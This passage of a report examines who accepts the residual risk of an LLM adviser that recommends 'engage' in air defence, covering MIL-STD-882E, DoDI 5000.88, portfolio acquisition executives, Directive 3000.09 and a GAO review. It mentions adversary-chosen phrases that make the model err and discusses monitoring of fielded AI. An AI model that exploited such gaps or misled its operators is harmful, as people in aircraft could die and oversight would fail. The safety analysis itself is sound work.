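The House definition suits the adviser better because it includes near misses. Suppose that in the first month of service the adviser recommends "engage" for a helicopter, and the operator recognises it and holds fire. Nobody is hurt, so there is no mishap. Investigators load the saved context into the frozen model and get the same answer. If the claimed rate of 5 errors per million recommendations were right, the whole fleet would have had only about a 4% chance of producing any such error in its first 8,200 recommendations, so the claim now looks doubtful.

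The program should then reopen the hazard, warn the other 49 batteries, which run the same weights, and add the phrase and its variants to the test set. If the risk turns out to be higher than the record states, the proper official has to accept the higher risk. Fixing the problem with an extra rule in ordinary code that withholds "engage" for such tracks keeps the LLM's test results valid, whereas adding a line to the LLM's instructions means running all 600,000 cases again.

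Task 304 also has contractors review mishaps from similar systems. When another program files a report about the same model, the adviser's record should therefore be reopened too, which is a good reason to have a central reporting program.

A low number of error reports does not prove that errors are rare, because crews report only the mistakes they notice. Courtney recommends automatic monitoring of fielded AI and quarterly joint reviews. He points out that the monthly reports under the January strategy track new capabilities instead. Investigators could check a random sample of the adviser's logged recommendations each quarter, as they would during silent running.

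## Who accepts the remaining risk and on what evidence

The air-defence program now has a hazard record, several safeguards and a list of things it could not show. An official still has to accept the remaining risk before any crew uses the adviser, and the program's risk rating determines how senior that official must be.

### The officials who sign

*Engineering of Defense Systems* (Department of Defense Instruction 5000.88, 2020) names the officials who accept the remaining risk. The 2012 text of MIL-STD-882E referred readers to an older acquisition instruction, whose engineering rules moved into 5000.88 in November 2020.

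| Risk | Who accepts it | Must the user representative agree first? |
|---|---|---|
| High | The service's acquisition executive, or the department's | Yes |
| Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer | Yes |
| Medium or Low | The program manager | No |

If the batteries belong to the Army, the acquisition executive is an assistant secretary. A program executive officer oversees a group of related programs, and a program manager usually runs one.

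The *user representative* is a command that represents the system's users, and MIL-STD-882E requires its official to be a peer of the official who accepts the risk. For the adviser, the users would be air-defence crews. The people most likely to die from a wrong "engage" recommendation are helicopter crews from other units and airline passengers, who have no representative in the process. The program could also ask the Army's aviation command to agree, although the instruction does not require this.

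DoDI 5000.88 does not forbid accepting a High risk. Fielding reviews must cover every High and Serious risk, so senior officials should at least hear about those. The program office can accept a Medium risk on its own.

Instruction 5000.88 still appears to be in force. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, a list with entries as late as 28 August 2026, shows no change to it since 2020, although the department amended its broader acquisition instruction in April 2026.

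### Portfolio acquisition executives

In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that program executive offices would become *portfolio acquisition executives* (PAEs). *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026) quotes him as saying that the chain of authority would run "directly from the program manager to the PAE". The U.S. Air Force changed the titles on 4 July 2026 and told staff to read the old title as the new one in its process manual until the relevant policy changes. Instruction 5000.88 still uses the old title, so the natural reading is that a PAE now accepts Serious risks. The other two rows of the table stay the same.

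The bigger change is that the same person also controls other program decisions. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* gives PAEs the authority to direct program outcomes, move money and quickly adjust a system's features, so that they deliver on time and under budget. The Air Force has also delegated to its PAEs most decisions about whether a program may proceed, except for some of the largest and most closely watched programs. *Army Seeks to Accelerate Capability Delivery With New Materiel Release Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Army shifted authority over *materiel release* to its PAEs in July 2026. Materiel release is the Army's decision that equipment is safe, suitable and supportable enough to issue to troops.

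A single PAE could therefore be responsible for the adviser's schedule, accept its Serious risks and release it to the batteries. The advantage is that an official who controls the money can pay for another interlock instead of accepting the risk. But the resulting delay would count against that official's own delivery record. Program executive officers had the same conflict of interest, though with less authority over the outcome.

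The user representative can still refuse to agree to a Serious risk, and 5000.88 also requires periodic reviews by an independent team. The service's acquisition executive approves the team's members, who must be free of the program office's influence, and receives their findings directly.

### How the control category picks the signer

Nobody can link the adviser's weights to its requirements, so some of the level-of-rigor tasks will stay incomplete and the program has to record the resulting risk. The control category chosen much earlier then determines who signs:

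| Case made for the adviser | Software criticality index | Recorded risk | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 2: the crew has seconds to act and nothing else to check | 1 | High | Army acquisition executive |
| Category 3: independent safeguards cover each hazard | 2 | Serious | PAE |
| Category 4: the adviser only informs the operator | 3 | Medium | Program manager |

The LLM and its test results could be identical in all three rows. Moving from category 2 to category 3 takes new safeguards, but moving from 3 to 4 may take only a paragraph arguing that the operator can ignore the advice. That second change also removes the PAE and the user representative from the decision. A program manager who is behind schedule has an incentive to accept that argument, so the independent review team should confirm the category early, before anyone knows which tasks will remain incomplete.

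The interlock, the corridor block and the rule against recommending "engage" for silent aircraft outside corridors give the adviser a reasonable case for category 3. Its mishap rating of Catastrophic and Remote also makes the risk Serious, so the form goes to the PAE under both ratings. If the ratings called for different officials, the more senior one should sign.

### Telling an unknown probability from a low one

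MIL-STD-882E has six probability levels, and none of them means "unknown". An analyst without data still has to pick one, and a PAE who reads "Remote" on a form cannot tell whether it rests on 600,000 trials or on a guess. The acceptance package should therefore list what the program measured, under which conditions, and what it did not measure. For the adviser, the list could look like this:

| Question | Answer | Basis |
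|---|---|---|
| How often does the LLM wrongly recommend "engage" in simulation? | Below 5 in a million | 600,000 cases without an error |
| How often does it do so on real peacetime traffic? | Below 1 in 2,700 | 30 days of silent running without an error |
| How many errors get past the crew and the safeguards? | Below 1 in 100 | 300 errors in trials, all stopped |
| How many get past a crew after six months of correct advice? | Unknown | No trial has lasted that long |
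| How often is the LLM wrong when an enemy chooses the wording? | Unknown | Searches found some phrases; nobody can say how many remain |
| How often is it wrong on the first night of a war? | Unknown | No data |

The unknown rows can outweigh the measured ones. Suppose 1,000 of a battery's 20,000 recommendations come during a war. For the other 19,000, the measured limits give at most about a 0.1% chance of a mishap. Suppose also that in wartime, with transponders jammed and unfamiliar aircraft about, the LLM is wrong once in 1,000 times and 10% of those errors get through. The expected number of mishaps per battery is then

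19,000 × 0.000005 × 0.01 + 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 0.001 + 0.1

The wartime figures are guesses, but they account for 99% of the total. If they are right, the mishap is Probable instead of Remote, the risk is High, and the form should go to the acquisition executive. Even a slight worsening in wartime could move the mishap out of the Remote band, because the measured limits already put it at the top of that band.

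When a rating depends on an unknown, the form should show the rating with and without the pessimistic guess, and should go to the official who would have to sign if the guess were right. That official can still accept the risk, but will know that part of the rating is a guess. Treating every unknown as the worst case would be too strict, because it would block almost any new weapon.

The package should give the expected number of mishaps across the fleet, list the incomplete rigor tasks, and state whether more money would complete them. More money would not complete the analysis of learned behaviour, and an official who assumes that it will be completed later is accepting a different risk from the one on the form. The official also needs the best evidence against the adviser, a list of what the vendor refused to disclose, and an estimate of how often crews misidentify aircraft without the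 adviser.

The PAE can attach conditions to acceptance. For example, the PAE could approve "engage" recommendations only in peacetime exercises and limit the adviser to "hold" and "identify further" in war until data from realistic jamming trials are available. The acceptance form should also have an expiry date and cover only one model version.

### Weapon safety boards and Directive 3000.09

Some weapons need approvals beyond risk acceptance. The services have boards of safety specialists that review weapons independently of the program office. The Navy created its Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board after a fire on the aircraft carrier *Forrestal* killed 134 sailors in 1967, and the board has a separate panel for software. Instruction 5000.69, issued in August 2023, covers joint reviews of weapons and lasers, so that a weapon used by several services does not have to go through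 each board in turn.

These boards examine the evidence and make recommendations, but they do not replace the official who accepts the risk. They grew out of concern about explosives, fuzes and accidental launches. The program should ask for a review even though the adviser contains no explosives and sends no commands to the launchers, because the fire-control interlock is part of a weapon and its designers now rely on it to stop an LLM's mistakes.

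Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, covers how much a weapon may do without a person. The January 2023 edition defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

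The adviser would not need the senior review, because an operator still selects which targets to engage. The directive classes such a weapon as *semi-autonomous* even if software finds, identifies and prioritises the targets. The exemption applies whether or not the operator would notice a mistake.

Other parts of the directive do apply to semi-autonomous weapons, and some are demanding. Testing has to be realistic and include an adversary who adapts. Designers have to minimise *unintended engagements*, meaning force against people or objects that the operators did not intend to target. Shooting down a friendly helicopter qualifies, however the dispute over the word "mishap" is resolved. The directive also calls for technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. Engineers could explain the adviser's search software and safeguards and replay any recommendation, but they could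 not fully explain why the LLM made it.

If the program later let "engage" launch a missile unless the operator vetoed it, the battery would become an autonomous weapon under human supervision. It still might not need the senior review, because the directive exempts some supervised weapons that defend crewed sites against sudden or massed attacks.

The 2024 defence authorisation act requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, which makes quiet changes harder.

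### The board that can waive requirements

The January 2026 AI strategy, which also set the 30-day target for new models, created a Barrier Removal Board. Kane and Chaudhry report that the board can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that no act of Congress imposes. They think many of the barriers were overdue for removal, but criticise the White House's June memorandum for making assurance one of its four pillars without naming an office to do the work or directing money to it.

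There is no public sign that the board has waived a system-safety requirement, but it may have the power to. 5000.88 cites statutes for its rules on reliability, environmental review and munitions that resist accidental detonation, but none for using MIL-STD-882E or for the list of officials who accept risk. Those last two rules look like department policy, which the board can waive. It is less clear whether the board's authority extends beyond testing, contracting and hiring.

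The unchanged entry for 5000.88 in the department's list of instructions is weak evidence that the board has left safety requirements in place, because a waiver for one program would not appear there. The board could also affect safety without changing or waiving anything in 5000.88. If it waived a test requirement for the adviser, the PAE would still have to sign, but more rows in the package would read "unknown". The hazard record should include any waiver that affects the adviser, the name of the official who granted it, and the evidence that will now be missing.

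### What the congressional watchdog found

The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 14 October, gives a rare view of how Pentagon AI projects manage risk. The GAO, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

The GAO was checking progress on "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memo set out six tenets, which include oversight, verification and monitoring. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the ten officials answered as follows:

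| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Operational risks | Six offices had identified some; four had not |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Project requirements | Four said that none matched the tenets |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up or begun to |

The central office also had problems. The council that was supposed to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. The division responsible for Responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. By April, 29 of the 64 planned pieces of work were unfinished. The Pentagon agreed to clarify the council's role and address the staffing, but NPR reports that it had done neither by 22 October.

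The answer about operational risks is the most worrying for a safety engineer, because an office that has identified no risks may not have looked for them. It may also have looked carefully and found none, and some of the projects were at an early stage, which could also explain the answer.

The sample is too small to show how common any of this is. The Pentagon had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and the GAO warns against generalising from its sample of ten. The survey also ran from June to August 2025, before the January 2026 strategy, so it cannot show that strategy's effects. Its questions covered tenets from a memo, and the review's director, Alissa Czyz, told NPR that the memo is not a department instruction. Whether a project follows the memo does not show whether it has a complete hazard record under MIL-STD-882E.

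### Whether AI is lowering the thresholds

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI is entering military use because its promoters are weakening the standard of acceptable risk. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry.

One approach starts from the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who developed early methods of risk analysis for nuclear power. A society first decides how much risk it will tolerate from a technology, which sets a *risk threshold* above which someone has to act. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people. He held that in a democracy, experts calculate the risks and others decide whether to accept them.

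Nobody has made such a decision for AI, according to Khlaaf and Myers West. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have instead set their own risk tolerances, which they justify by citing an arms race with China. The companies also use safety engineering terms but change their meanings. A traditional safety case shows that a system meets a target set by someone else, whereas Google DeepMind's framework refers to a target *based on* a safety case. Officials who hear the term may assume that the traditional work has been done. Broad tests of a model's capabilities then replace tests for a particular use, although no aviation regulator would approve "vehicles" as a general category.

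The Pentagon's defenders can reply that military safety rules have always let officials accept risk to get troops a capability they urgently need. A battery without the adviser may also shoot down friendly aircraft or fail to stop a hostile one. Hegseth uses the same kind of comparison to argue for speed.

The reply is largely right about the text of the rules. Khlaaf and Myers West describe MIL-STD-882 as defining thresholds for acceptable risk, but the standard sets no maximum. The thresholds in its matrix determine who has to sign the form accepting a risk, and an acquisition executive may accept even a High risk. Change 1 did not loosen the matrix for AI. An AI company does not sign the form, although it may be the only source for much of the evidence.

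But the rules allow a particular kind of trade, in which a named official accepts a known hazard of a specific system after seeing a rating. For Serious and High risks, the users' representative also has to agree. A general statement that delay is more dangerous than imperfect AI does not identify or rate such a hazard, so the PAE cannot use it to judge whether this adviser is worth its risk in these batteries. The reply also depends on weighing the wartime error rate against the benefit, which the PAE cannot do if that rate is unknown.

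The charge that programs are quietly lowering the standard is therefore more plausible for how they classify systems than for the risk matrix. A program can describe the adviser as category 4, remove inconvenient tasks as "not applicable", or interpret "mishap" too narrowly to include a mistaken engagement. The numbers in the standard stay the same, but a more junior official accepts the risk, or nobody does. It is hard to establish whether programs are doing this, because hazard records are rarely public. It is not publicly known, for instance, whether anyone rated and accepted the mishap risk of using Maven in the war with Iran.

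Khlaaf and Myers West go too far when they rule out human performance as a benchmark. Their argument that AI fails in different and unpredictable ways is a good reason not to rely on averages alone. But an official needs to know how often unaided crews shoot at friendly aircraft to judge whether fielding the adviser would increase or reduce deaths. The package should also show which of the adviser's errors crews would not make.

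Their demand for a threshold set in advance is easier to defend, and a rough one can be worked out. Suppose 2,000 aircrew regularly fly near the batteries, and each mishap kills four of them. At the measured limits, the fleet would average 0.05 mishaps in ten years, or about 10 deaths a year per million aircrew, which is a tenth of Starr's limit for nuclear power. With the wartime guesses, it would average about five mishaps, or 1,000 deaths a year per million, which is ten times the limit. Soldiers accept dangers that a power station's neighbours do not, so Starr's limit may not suit them. The Army could choose another, as long as it did so before seeing the adviser's results.

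The GAO could settle part of the dispute with a different survey. It could obtain the hazard records for a sample of AI tools that help select targets and note the control category, the unfinished rigor tasks, any waivers, and the rank of the official who signed.
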